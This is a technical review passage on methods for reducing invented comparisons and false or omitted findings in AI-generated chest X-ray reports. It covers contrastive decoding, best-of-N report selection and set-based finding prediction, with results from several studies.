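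Kang and colleagues trained one version of MedGemma-4B on single images and another on images plus the context available to the radiologist, including other views, the indication and up to two previous examinations. They then tested both versions without any context and counted reports that contained at least one of 33 terms, such as "new", "unchanged" or "improved". The version trained with context used these terms in 10.7% of findings sections, compared with 22.9% for the single-image version, and in 25.8% of impressions, compared with 43.8%. Its training cases included some with earlier studies and some without, so it could learn to make comparisons mainly when an earlier study was available.

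The word list makes these percentages approximate. "Increased" can describe lung markings on a single film, so some of the counted reports may contain no comparison. The list also lacks "again", which signaled an invented comparison in the greedy report that Zhang and colleagues printed.

Another approach is to correct the training reports. In *LLM-RG4*, Wang, Sun and colleagues first examined the roughly 16,900 MIMIC-CXR training cases that had one frontal view and no earlier examination. Of these reports, 40% included a comparison and 16% mentioned an earlier procedure, probably because the collection does not contain every patient's full history. Selecting cases without an earlier examination was therefore not enough to remove such references from the training data.

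They instead had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rewrite reports from the whole collection to match the inputs a report generator would receive. The task had four versions, with one view or two and with or without the previous report. A small classifier called DiscBERT checked each rewritten report for information that the inputs could not support and sent failures back for up to three rounds. To protect the medical content, they discarded any case where rewriting changed the CheXbert labels of the impression. This left about 172,600 training cases for the version with one view and no previous report.

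When the input was one frontal view with no earlier report, 1.5% of LLM-RG4's findings sections contained information that the input could not support. The figure was 54.9% for an early version of CheXagent, 91.7% for R2GenGPT, and 88.5% for the radiologists' original reports. These percentages cover comparisons as well as mentions of earlier procedures, other views and conversations with doctors.

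The cleaned reports seem to explain most of the improvement. CXRMate, an older and simpler model, had a rate of 1.0% after it was retrained on the same reports. But DiscBERT both filtered the training data and scored the results, so any phrase it failed to recognize would be missed in both steps. Doctors labeled 200 reports to check DiscBERT.

### What the referring doctor suspected

The indication can lead a model to report a finding that the image does not show. If it reads "shortness of breath, suspected heart failure", the model may report edema because reports with that indication often mention it. The suspicion is useful evidence about the patient, but it does not show that edema is visible on the film.

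*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested how misleading text affects models' readings of 240 MIMIC-CXR films. A radiologist confirmed the main finding on each film and prepared text that suggested a different one. Ten models then had to choose one of 12 labels. MedGemma 1.5 4B was right 31.7% of the time from the film alone and 17.9% of the time with a misleading indication. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell less, from 30.4% to 27.9%. When the indication turned a correct answer into a wrong one, both models chose the suggested finding about 70% of the time.

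A preliminary note that stated the wrong finding reduced accuracy more, to 12.1% for MedGemma and 10.8% for GPT-5.5. An accurate indication raised GPT-5.5's score to 37.1%. All these scores are low, and GPT-5.5 identified only about 73 films correctly without text, so the figures for changed answers are based on small samples.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, found a much larger effect. They asked models whether films were normal or abnormal and gave them clinical text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. When they changed the film and kept the correct text, its accuracy was still 82%.

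But GPT-5 also scored 83% from the text alone and only 67% from the image alone. The text therefore revealed much more than a typical indication does, and following it was usually the better strategy. The experiment shows that text can override the image, but it probably exaggerates the effect of a line such as "fever and cough".

Both studies used multiple-choice or yes/no decisions. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested full reports in *CCD* by adding sections of the original report to the prompt of LLaVA-Med, a general medical model. Adding the indication section raised CheXbert F1 from 7.5 to 14.4 for cardiomegaly and from 11.6 to 15.1 for edema, on a 100-point scale, but lowered it from 54.2 to 48.4 for effusion and from 43.1 to 37.5 for atelectasis. The comparison section did more harm, reducing the effusion score to 41.8. They attribute the losses to overreliance on clinical text.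 The F1 scores do not show whether the model invented more effusions or missed more, and LLaVA-Med was a weak report generator even without the added text.

Withholding the indication is not an obvious solution. When Kang and colleagues used it as input alongside the images, precision on impressions rose from 55.7% to 58.5% and recall from 58.1% to 59.1%. It made almost no difference on findings sections.

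### How contrastive decoding works

The SelfCue system described earlier used contrastive decoding to strengthen findings that a probe had detected. Researchers more often use it to weaken the language prior. They run the model twice at each step, once normally and once with the image hidden or distorted, and adjust the scores by the difference. *CONCOR* (2026) gives the general formula, which has the same form as SelfCue's:

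z_CD = (1 + α)z − αz⁻

Here z is a token's score in the normal run and z⁻ is its score in the altered run. If p and q are the token's probabilities in those runs, its new probability is proportional to p^(1+α)/q^α, or p²/q when α = 1.

Suppose the model has written "cardiomegaly" and must now choose between "Mild", which begins "Mild pulmonary edema", and "No". In the second run, a black box covers the lungs. These probabilities are invented:

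| | "Mild" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Full image (p) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Lungs covered (q) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| p²/q | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| New probability | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The lung image lowers the probability of edema from 0.80 to 0.60, and greedy decoding would normally still report edema. Contrastive decoding counts the evidence from the image twice, so the report states that there is no edema.

The method has no effect if covering the lungs doesn't change the probabilities, because p²/q equals p when p and q are equal. A model that gives "Mild" a probability of 0.90 whether the lungs are visible or covered will still write it, although this is the clearest case of a finding that does not come from the image. The contrast can also remove a real finding. If the edema is real but the model misreads the lungs as fairly clear, the numbers could be the same as those in the table.

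Most versions also exclude any token whose normal probability is less than a fraction β of the highest one. This plausibility constraint prevents the subtraction from promoting absurd words. With β = 0.5, "No" remains a candidate in the example because 0.40 is more than half of 0.60. If the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.30, "No" would be excluded, and the contrast could not change the result.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that much of the reported success on ordinary photographs comes from this constraint rather than the contrast. The constraint removes so many tokens that sampling behaves almost like greedy decoding, and using it alone improved scores about as much as the full methods did. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reached the same conclusion for free text. The objection is weaker when a study compares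 its method with greedy decoding, because the constraint never excludes the most probable token and so cannot change a greedy report on its own.

### Writing each region separately

Srivastava and colleagues' method, CWCD, combines contrastive decoding with separate generation of each part of the report. It divides the findings into eight categories, such as lungs, pleura and cardiovascular. LLaVA-Rad generates the text for each category from the image and a short prompt, without the text from the other categories, so "cardiomegaly" in the cardiovascular part cannot influence the sentence about edema in the lung part. The contrastive step, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, compares the full film with a copy in which black boxes cover the regions relevant to that category.

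On 912 MIMIC-CXR films, precision rose from 65.5% for ordinary LLaVA-Rad to 68.6%, while recall fell from 63.4% to 61.1%. Tests of each part show where the change came from (scores out of 100):

| Version | RadGraph-F1 | F1 over 55 labels |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous report | 24.1 | 62.1 |
| One continuous report with contrast | 24.7 | 60.0 |
| Separate categories, no contrast | 27.3 | 62.6 |
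| Separate categories with contrast (CWCD) | 28.0 | 62.5 |

Writing the categories separately accounts for more than 80% of the gain in RadGraph-F1. Adding the contrast lowered the label score for one continuous report and hardly changed it for separate categories.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the changes in precision and recall also had little to do with the contrast. At β = 0.9, the contrast can replace the model's first choice only with a token at least 90% as probable, so it rarely has any effect. Precision was still 68.8% and recall 61.1%, almost the same as at β = 0.5.

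Besides the fresh start, CWCD differs from the continuous version in having a separate adapter, a small set of additional trained parameters, for each category. Both versions have the same total number of trained parameters, but each of CWCD's adapters can specialize in one part of the report. Testing the fresh start with a single shared adapter would show how much of the gain comes from removing the earlier text.

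For the MIMIC-CXR tests, the black boxes came from annotations based on radiologists' markings and eye movements. A hospital would not have these annotations for a new film, and the boxes' positions reveal where a radiologist found something to describe. This information cannot explain most of the gain, because the version without contrast used no boxes. On IU-Xray, where a detection model predicted the boxes, precision rose from 81.9% to 89.2% and recall fell from 83.8% to 82.6%.

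CWCD is also slow because it runs the model twice for every token in all eight categories. Co-author Mingchen Gao calls the project "exploratory" in *New AI method curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026).

### Adding evidence from a classifier

Zhang, Meng and colleagues designed CCD in response to their results with the indication. It uses evidence from a separate image classifier, which gives each of 14 findings a probability s. In the first stage, CCD adds the findings with s above 0.5 to the prompt. It then averages the model's log-probabilities with and without this list, rather than subtracting one set from the other as the method's name suggests.

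The second stage adjusts the scores of the tokens that name each finding. It calculates log(s/(1 − s)), where s is the classifier's probability for the finding, limits the result to between −log 10 and log 10, and adds half of it to the token's score. A probability of 0.9 for effusion triples the odds of the corresponding token, since √9 = 3, and a probability of 0.1 cuts them to a third. One weakness is that the word "effusion" appears in both "small effusion" and "no effusion", so making it more likely does not determine which phrase the model writes.

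Zhang, Meng and colleagues tested CCD on MAIRA-2 with single frontal images from MIMIC-CXR. RadGraph-F1 rose from 16.2 to 19.0, and CheXbert F1 rose from 16.1 to 27.1 over five common findings and from 10.6 to 16.0 over 14 categories. An ordinary contrastive method that distorts the image and uses no classifier reached a CheXbert F1 of 15.5 over the 14 categories, although its RadGraph-F1 was slightly below the baseline. CCD's gains were small on CheXpert Plus, where RadGraph-F1 rose from 14.3 to 14.9.

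These baselines are surprisingly low. Seibold and colleagues measured a CheXbert micro-F1 of 0.551 for MAIRA-2 on MIMIC-CXR, or 55.1 on this scale. Different averaging could explain part of the gap, but CCD might help less if the model already performed well. The main results also don't show whether CCD makes a model less sensitive to a misleading indication, because they measure overall report quality.

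Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, instead trained a model to use classifier evidence internally. LEAD attaches 14 small classifiers to the image encoder and feeds their features into every layer of the language model. At each layer, it updates the activations h for a token as follows:

h′ = h + αW(g ⊙ m)

The vector m contains the classifier features, adapted to that layer and token. The gate g holds values between 0 and 1 that control how much of each feature passes through, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The features can therefore strongly affect whether the model writes "no" or "small" but have no effect when it writes "the". Training sets the matrix W and the scaling factor α.

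LEAD raised the macro-F1 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on CheXpert Plus from 0.274 to 0.346 and its GREEN score from 0.210 to 0.235. Putting the classifiers' positive findings in the prompt as text raised macro-F1 only to 0.291, and training the classifiers without feeding their features to the language model left it at 0.275. This is good evidence that it matters how the classifiers' output enters the language model. The benefit of LEAD was much smaller in the 2-billion-parameter version, where macro-F1 rose from 0.236 to 0.242.

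LEAD's classifiers cover the same 14 categories as the F1 score, so the score is well suited to showing LEAD's strengths. LEAD can still make errors outside those categories. In one published example, it correctly reported an enlarged heart and a small left effusion that the ordinary model had reported as absent. The same LEAD report began with the "interval removal" of a catheter, a comparison not found in the reference report.

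### Whether fewer false findings mean more omissions

If a method simply makes a model more reluctant to report abnormalities, it will remove true findings along with false ones. Precision should then rise and recall should fall. Two of the studies give both figures before and after the change:

| Change | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad to CWCD | MIMIC-CXR | 65.5% → 68.6% | 63.4% → 61.1% |
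| LLaVA-Rad to CWCD | IU-Xray | 81.9% → 89.2% | 83.8% → 82.6% |
| MedGemma-4B trained with context, tested without | Findings | 42.3% → 42.8% | 41.4% → 41.6% |
| MedGemma-4B trained with context, tested without | Impressions | 56.3% → 54.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

CWCD shows the expected trade-off between unsupported findings and recall, with a smaller loss of recall on IU-Xray. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, invented comparisons fell by about half in findings sections and by about 40% in impressions, with almost no change in recall. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can drop "unchanged" from "unchanged small left effusion" and still report the effusion, whereas a model that stops reporting doubtful edema will miss some patients who have it.

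LLM-RG4 made few unsupported comparisons. Its recall was 59.3%, compared with 49.1% for PromptMRG, the best earlier model for which Wang, Sun and colleagues list both recall and precision. LLM-RG4's precision was lower, at 58.3% compared with 61.8%. Its training also gave extra weight to sentences about abnormalities, which probably raised recall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cleaning the reports. The main CCD and LEAD results for report generation are only combined scores, which could have improved through fewer false findings, fewer omissions or both.

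## Generating several reports and selecting one

Software can generate N complete reports for the same film, called the candidate pool, and return the one that seems best. This method is known as best-of-N sampling and doesn't require retraining the model. The model starts each report afresh, so an early mistake in one doesn't affect the others, and the software can discard a report that went wrong in its first sentence. Choosing the best report is the hard part, because a new patient has no reference report to compare the candidates with.

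### Choosing the report that agrees most with the others

Clinical Consensus Selection (CCS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, scores each candidate by its similarity to the rest of the pool. The software samples N reports, usually eight, and calculates a similarity score u for every pair. It then averages each report's similarity to the other N − 1 reports and returns the one with the highest average:

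ŷ = the report yⱼ with the largest value of (1/(N − 1)) ∑ₖ u(yⱼ, yₖ)

where the sum runs over every report k except j. Eight reports make 28 pairs. If the pool has only two reports, both have the same average, so the method needs at least three.

Suppose a film shows an enlarged heart, pulmonary edema and a small effusion. Report 1 mentions the enlarged heart and the edema, report 2 mentions all three findings, and report 3 mentions only the enlarged heart. One possible score for the similarity of two reports is F1, which here is twice the number of findings they share divided by the sum of the number of findings in each.

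| | Similarity to the other two | Average | F1 against the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 0.80 and 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Report 2 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Report 3 | 0.67 and 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

CCS returns report 1, whose F1 is slightly higher than the 0.77 average from picking at random. But report 1 omits the effusion, and CCS rejects report 2 only because that report mentions a finding the other two leave out.

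CCS is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that chooses the output with the lowest expected error instead of the highest probability (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *It's MBR All the Way Down*). The model's own samples stand in for the unknown correct answer. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the method as picking the most central member of the pool. The central report is a good choice when the candidates make different errors, but not when most of them make the same one.

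This approach can solve the problem of competing wordings. In the earlier example, greedy decoding produced a denial of effusion because four sentences reporting one split a combined probability of 0.60. Suppose u is 1 when two sentences have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. In a large pool sampled at temperature 1, each effusion sentence agrees with about 60% of the candidates and the denial with about 40%, so CCS selects a sentence reporting the effusion. But at temperature 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues used as their standard setting, only 36% of samples report the effusion, so CCS selects the denial.

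### Results on three collections

Zhang and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter report generator and tested it on 2,461 MIMIC-CXR examinations, using only frontal images. They measured CheXbert F1, weighting each category by how common it is.

| Method | F1, 14 categories | F1, five common findings |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.411 | 0.497 |
| One sample at temperature 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.504 |
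| CCS, eight samples | 0.471 | 0.537 |

Across 14 categories, sampling alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement over greedy decoding. Across the five common findings, selection produced about four-fifths of the improvement. F1 rose for all five, by between 0.024 for cardiomegaly and 0.041 for edema, but reached only 0.151 for consolidation. These combined scores do not show whether the selected reports had fewer omissions, fewer false findings or both.

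The gains with other models were uneven. With Libra, F1 over 14 categories on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.515 for one sample to 0.535 for the selected report. The next table gives the same comparison on the other two collections.

| Model | IU-Xray (3,307 films) | CheXpert Plus (62 films) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.059 → 0.059 | 0.287 → 0.298 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 0.473 → 0.477 | 0.501 → 0.547 |
| Libra | 0.460 → 0.482 | 0.550 → 0.559 |

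LLaVA-Rad had the largest gain, on CheXpert Plus, but that test was so small that a few films could account for it. On IU-Xray, only Libra improved by more than 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their method outperforms general best-of-N methods, including some that select by the model's own probabilities. Selecting the most probable candidate, like beam search, favors stock phrases whether or not they fit the film. No radiologist assessed the selected reports, so all of these results depend on automatic comparison with the reference reports.

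The gains grew as the pool increased from two reports to 16, but each doubling added less. On one graphics processor, generating four candidates together took about 1.4 times as long as generating one report, while eight took 2.0 times as long and 16 took 3.0 times as long. Eight reports still require roughly eight times the computation of one, so a hospital server that was already busy might slow down by more than these factors.

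A useful pool needs some variety, and at temperature 0 all the candidates would be identical. But raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 lowered the average quality of single samples, from a RadGraph-F1 of 0.199 to 0.167. CCS also improved on pools from beam search, even though those candidates were less varied.

### What the similarity score measures

The results above use a similarity score that Zhang and colleagues call "image-grounded". It comes from an embedding model, which converts an image or a text into a vector. They trained this model on pairs of X-rays and reports so that each X-ray's vector would be close to that of its own report and far from those of other reports. Reports that suit similar X-rays should therefore have similar vectors.

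When CCS selects a report, however, the embedding model processes only the candidates' text, so the software compares the reports with each other and never with the test film. If six of eight candidates describe edema that is not there, they agree with each other as much as they would if the edema were real. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive choices made with this score are not evidence of "direct visual grounding".

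Training the embedding model on X-rays also made little difference to the results. The F1 over 14 categories was 0.470 before this training and 0.471 afterwards. RaTEScore, a text-only measure of whether two reports contain the same medical terms, gave 0.468.

Most of the selection scores that Zhang and colleagues tried did best when the same score was used to evaluate the results. Selecting by RadGraph-F1, for example, gave a RadGraph-F1 of 0.239, compared with 0.213 for the embedding model. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, using MIMIC-CXR, 13 versions of report generators and 32 samples per film. Selecting by RadGraph-F1 instead of by agreement on the 14 CheXbert labels raised average RadGraph-F1 by 0.043 but lowered micro-F1 on the labels by 0.028. A higher score on the measure used for selection is therefore weak evidence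 that the reports are more accurate.

### The oracle gap

To find out how much selection could improve, Zhang and colleagues calculated an oracle score. For each film, the oracle compares every candidate with the radiologist's report and picks the highest-scoring one. The oracle scored much higher than a single sample, and CCS closed only part of the gap. They conclude that selection is a critical bottleneck, since the model often generates a better report than the one it returns.

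The oracle gap overstates what a practical method could gain, because the oracle selects using the reference report, which is not available for a new patient. The oracle also chooses separately for each measure, so it may pick one candidate for its CheXbert F1 and another for its RadGraph-F1, and there may be no single report with both scores.

Part of the gap is also due to chance. Suppose eight reports are equally accurate, but differences in wording make their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest will on average be about 0.07 above the mean. Oracle selection would then seem to yield a better report when none existed, and the apparent gain would grow with the number of reports.

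Zhao and colleagues used a measure that depends less on wording. For 64% of MIMIC-CXR films, on average, at least one of the 32 candidates had no errors in its 14 labels. On 51% of films, the report selected by their rule, which also used evidence from the image, had more label errors than another candidate. Better selection could therefore correct some omissions without a better report generator. But some of the candidates without label errors may have been lucky guesses, and a report with perfect labels can still give the wrong side or severity.

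### When most candidates omit a finding

Suppose a faint effusion appears in 30% of the reports a model generates for an X-ray. Among eight independent samples, the chance that at least one includes the effusion is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, but the chance that a majority (five or more) include it is only 6%. A rule that followed the majority would therefore nearly always omit the effusion, whereas returning one sample at random would include it in 30% of cases.

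A larger pool makes this worse, with the chance of a majority falling to about 0.5% for 32 samples. Voting strengthens the model's existing tendency, so it helps when the model usually gets the finding right. If each sample mentions the finding with probability 0.7, a majority of eight samples does so 81% of the time. CCS compares whole reports instead of voting on each finding, so a report with a minority finding can still be selected if it agrees with the others on everything else. Disagreement within the pool could also serve as a warning, but CCS discards that information by returning only one report.

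Normal reports also have an advantage because they resemble each other, while abnormal reports can differ in many ways. Suppose three of eight candidates are normal, and the other five describe the same shadow as consolidation, atelectasis, pneumonia, edema and a mass. If two reports count as identical when neither lists an abnormality, each normal report has an average similarity of 2/7, or 0.29. Each abnormal report has an average of 0, because no two share a label. CCS would return a normal report even though five candidates described an abnormality.

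Zhang and colleagues call this tendency "silence bias". In their experiment, selecting by agreement on all 14 CheXbert labels gave an F1 of 0.446 on those same labels, slightly worse than the 0.452 for a single sample. On MIMIC-CXR, however, Zhao and colleagues found that agreement on the 14 labels gave the highest average F1 on findings of the nine similarity scores they tested. Its micro-F1 was 0.593, compared with 0.572 for an embedding model. The two studies used different generators, pool sizes and ways of averaging F1, so it is unclear when the bias outweighs the benefit of comparing labels directly.

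Lowering the threshold can recover findings that only a minority of reports mention. Zhao and colleagues counted how many of 32 reports by Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned each finding. Requiring a majority, at least 17 reports, gave an average recall of 0.33 and a precision of 0.53. Requiring only three reports raised recall to 0.59 but cut precision to 0.33. A threshold of ten gave the best micro-F1, 0.644, compared with 0.614 for a majority and 0.594 for three reports.

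Requiring a majority is usually too strict because of how F1 is calculated. F1 equals 2TP/(S + R), where TP is the number of correct findings, S is the number stated and R is the number in the references. Stating one more finding that has probability p of being correct adds an expected 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 approximately when p is greater than half the current F1. If the current F1 for a rare finding is 0.4, stating it is worthwhile when p is above about 0.2. The share of votes is not the same as the probability of being correct, so the best number of votes still has to be found by testing.

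### The selected report in the MIMIC-CXR case

Zhang and colleagues illustrate CCS with the film whose greedy and sampled reports appeared earlier. The report CCS selected describes a moderately enlarged heart, mild congestion of the lung vessels and pulmonary edema, and rules out focal consolidation, effusion and pneumothorax. Its CheXbert F1 is 1.0 over both five and 14 categories, and Zhang and colleagues write that it avoids the factual errors in the other two reports.

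The selected report includes the congestion that the sampled report left out, but it omits the rounded opacity at the base of the right lung. A doctor who reads only a general mention of edema would not know that there is a rounded area to investigate. The selected report also exaggerates the size of the heart, which the radiologist called mildly enlarged. It describes the catheter as "unchanged in position", although the model received no earlier film to compare, and it does not say where the tip is.

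The perfect score is surprising because lung opacity is one of the 14 CheXbert categories. Either the labeler missed the opacity in the reference, or the calculation did not include it. The report's RadGraph-F1 was only 0.286, which better reflects how much the two descriptions differ.

### Selecting by resemblance to radiologists' reports

Other methods compare each candidate with radiologists' reports about other patients. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, split each report into sentences and convert each sentence into a vector. One of their measures, the Chamfer distance, finds the closest sentence in report B for every sentence in report A, and the reverse, then averages the distances:

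D(A, B) = ½ [average over a of minᵦ d(a, b) + average over b of minₐ d(a, b)]

Here a and b are sentences from reports A and B, and d is the distance between their vectors. The order of the sentences has no effect. The software measures the distance from each candidate to the training reports and returns the closest candidate, for example the one with the smallest distance to its nearest training report.

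Selecting one report raised CheXbert F1 from 0.697 for a random candidate to 0.727 with GPT-5 mini, and from 0.644 to 0.676 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a simple prompt. These gains overstate the likely benefit, because they come from the best of at least a dozen selection rules, chosen separately for each measure after the results were known. Selection did not improve results for a model already trained with a reward for a small Chamfer distance to the reference reports.

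One version of the method also saves computing time by dropping candidates early. All the candidates produce a first sentence, the software drops the half that least resemble the training reports, and the process repeats until one remains. This used 42% to 60% fewer tokens than finishing every candidate. With the Chamfer distance, average CheXbert F1 was 0.667, compared with 0.676 for full selection and 0.637 for a random choice. But a candidate that begins with an unusual finding could be dropped early.

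*Transition-Aware best-of-N sampling for Longitudinal Chest X-ray Reports* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to patients with an earlier examination. The simplest version represents the change between visits by averaging the sentence vectors in the previous report and in the candidate, then subtracting one average from the other. The software compares this change with 22,745 changes between radiologists' consecutive reports and gives the best score to the candidate whose change is closest to a real one. A candidate that drops a chronic condition without comment should score badly.

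The test covered 1,727 pairs of visits, with five candidate reports for each and nine combinations of model and prompt. Averaged over all versions of the method, CheXbert F1 rose from 0.368 to 0.375 for findings sections and from 0.426 to 0.435 for impressions. RadGraph-F1 for impressions rose from 0.057 to 0.063. The method was compared only with choosing a report at random. The gains were generally smaller when the prompt included the previous report.

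Neither method uses the test film to select a report. A candidate that closely resembles a real report, or describes a common change between visits, can still be wrong about the patient. The transition method might make a correct report of a sudden pneumothorax less likely to be selected, since that change is much rarer than "no change".

*Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a selection method that combines agreement among reports with a check of each sentence. A small verifier model estimates the probability that each sentence is correct, and the software combines these estimates into a score for the report. It then groups reports with identical CheXbert labels, adds up the scores in each group and returns the highest-scoring report from the group with the highest total. A large group can still have the highest total when its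 individual reports score lower. For example, five normal reports with scores of 0.5 each total 2.5, while two reports of an effusion with scores of 0.9 each total 1.8.

### Using evidence from the image

Zhao and colleagues also tested a selection rule that does use the film. For each of the 14 findings, a simple statistical model estimates the probability that the finding is present from the output of an image classifier, the share of the 32 candidates that mention the finding, and how common it is in the training data. A candidate gains points for mentioning likely findings and loses points for mentioning unlikely ones or omitting likely ones. The rule returns the highest-scoring report unchanged.

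They compared this rule with greedy decoding, SDR, and a version of CCS that uses an embedding model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated all the reports, and the test covered 1,432 films from MIMIC-CXR and 446 from IU-Xray.

| Method | MIMIC-CXR macro-F1, 14 categories | MIMIC-CXR GREEN | IU-Xray macro-F1, 14 categories | IU-Xray micro-F1, five findings | IU-Xray GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.353 | 0.487 | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.573 |
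| CCS with an embedding model | 0.388 | 0.495 | 0.078 | 0 | 0.602 |
| SDR | 0.348 | 0.469 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| Selection with image evidence | 0.456 | 0.485 | 0.211 | 0.267 | 0.537 |

On MIMIC-CXR, CCS improved on greedy decoding, as Zhang and colleagues had found. On IU-Xray, where most films are normal, the reports CCS selected missed every case of atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and effusion. GREEN still rose, because normal statements count toward the score. SDR had the highest GREEN score on IU-Xray and the lowest macro-F1, as expected if it tended to select typical normal reports.

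The rule that used image evidence found many more abnormalities from the same candidates. However, Zhao and colleagues tuned it to maximize macro-F1 on labeled films from the same collections, which gives it an advantage on that score. The improvement could come from the image classifier, from the rule's greater tendency to report uncommon findings, or from both, and the comparison does not separate these effects. Its GREEN score was slightly lower than greedy decoding's on MIMIC-CXR and clearly lower on IU-Xray.

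## Checking findings separately from the wording

Selecting the best of several reports does not separate the findings from the wording. If the chosen report does not mention an effusion, readers cannot tell from the text whether the model failed to detect it or detected it and left it out. Developers have tried to make such errors visible by having the system decide on the findings before it writes any text, or by having separate software check the finished text against other evidence from the image.

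### Predicting the findings as a set

CheXTR, which Seibold and colleagues introduced in November 2026, has three parts: a set predictor that proposes findings, a resolver that selects which to keep, and a writer that turns them into sentences. In decision-first generation, one model answers yes/no questions and then writes the report in the same sequence. CheXTR separates determining the findings from writing the report, so developers can test or replace the components for either task alone.

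The training data came from radiologists' reports, each of which a language model converted into a list of findings. For example, "small bilateral pleural effusions" becomes a pleural effusion that is present, definite and mild, located at both lung bases. The vocabulary has 5,264 names and 187 anatomical regions. The lists leave out negative statements such as "no pneumothorax".

The set predictor has 70 queries, which are learned vectors that can each represent one finding. Attention layers let the queries collect information from the image patches. The predictor then estimates each query's gate, which is the probability that the query represents a finding, along with probabilities for the finding's name, location and attributes.

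During training, the software has to decide which query should learn which finding. The cost of assigning a query to a finding is

cost = −log g − log p + 3ℓ

where g is the gate, p is the probability the query gives to the finding's name, and ℓ is the error in its predicted location. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a report lists an effusion and then atelectasis. Query A has a gate of 0.9 and gives effusion a probability of 0.2 and atelectasis 0.7. Query B has a gate of 0.8 and gives effusion 0.6 and atelectasis 0.1. Ignoring location, assigning A to effusion and B to atelectasis gives a total loss of 4.24, while the reverse gives 1.20. The software therefore trains A on atelectasis and B on effusion, and it trains any query left without a finding to output "no finding". The order of findings in the report has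 no effect, whereas next-word training penalizes a model for stating a correct finding earlier than the radiologist did.

When CheXTR processes a new film, every query with a gate above 0.1 becomes a candidate. The resolver merges candidates with the same name, including those from different views, and estimates the probability that the examination shows that finding. It keeps the finding if this probability is at least 0.25, the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data.

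The writer can be a fixed template or a small language model. The template writes one sentence for each finding and adds normal statements, such as "no pneumothorax" when the set does not contain one. The language model has 2 billion parameters and cites the finding each sentence is based on.

### Comparison with an end-to-end model

The ordinary report generator that Seibold and colleagues trained for comparison uses the same image encoder, frontal training images and 2-billion-parameter language model as CheXTR. The table gives the scores on one frontal image per examination.

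| System | CheXbert micro-F1, MIMIC-CXR | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert micro-F1, OpenI | GREEN, OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end model | 0.540 | 0.309 | 0.528 | 0.526 |
| CheXTR with template | 0.626 | 0.289 | 0.556 | 0.510 |
| CheXTR with 2B writer | 0.606 | 0.320 | 0.549 | 0.586 |

The template's reports are the most accurate about abnormalities but have the lowest GREEN scores. On OpenI, all three systems score lower on GREEN than a single "normal" report used for every X-ray.

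Matching in any order explains little of the gain in F1. In a separate test that compared finding names with the reference, an ordinary classifier with the same encoder had an F1 of 0.480, and a set predictor trained for the same time on names alone had 0.484. When software extracted the findings from the end-to-end model's reports, their F1 was only 0.364, lower than the 0.413 for copying findings from similar training images. Some of that shortfall may come from extraction errors, but most of the benefit seems to come from training the system to recognize findings directly instead of through the wording of a report. The set format mainly adds locations and attributes.

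Recognizing findings remains the main limit. When the 2B writer received the findings from the radiologist's report instead of the predicted ones, its CheXbert F1 rose from 0.606 to 0.825.

### What the resolver drops and the writer adds

At the chosen threshold, CheXTR recovers 50% of the findings in the reference reports, and 48% of the findings it outputs match the reference. This test is strict because the names of the findings must match, and if CheXTR outputs a visible finding that the radiologist did not mention, it counts as wrong.

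Some of the missing findings were among the candidates. In one MIMIC-CXR case, the radiologist described small residual pneumothoraces beside two drainage catheters. The set predictor proposed a pneumothorax, but the resolver scored it just below 0.25 and dropped it. The template and the language model then both wrote that there was no pneumothorax. With the candidate list, developers can at least trace the error to the resolver, which they could not do from an end-to-end model's report. They could also change the template to list borderline findings for the radiologist instead of denying them.

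CheXTR also links each finding it reports to a region of the image, which helps a reader check the finding. On VinDr-CXR, an outside collection in which radiologists drew boxes around findings, the region contained the center of the radiologists' box for 96% of the findings CheXTR reported. But the regions covered 17% of the image on average, compared with 5% for the boxes. The regions also do not help a reader notice omitted findings, and CheXTR reported only 39% of the boxed findings, although this was more than any other model in the comparison.

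The language-model writer adds details that are not in its input. In 40% of its reports, it described a change since an earlier examination, although CheXTR had processed only the current one. In one case, it gave a distance for the tip of a breathing tube. These additions barely affect the paper's traceability score, the share of findings in the reports that appear in a cited line of the input, which was 99.7%. The score compares only the names of findings and the side of the body, so it would miss an invented distance or the word "unchanged". The template avoids these additions because it can write only the contents of the set and fixed normal statements.

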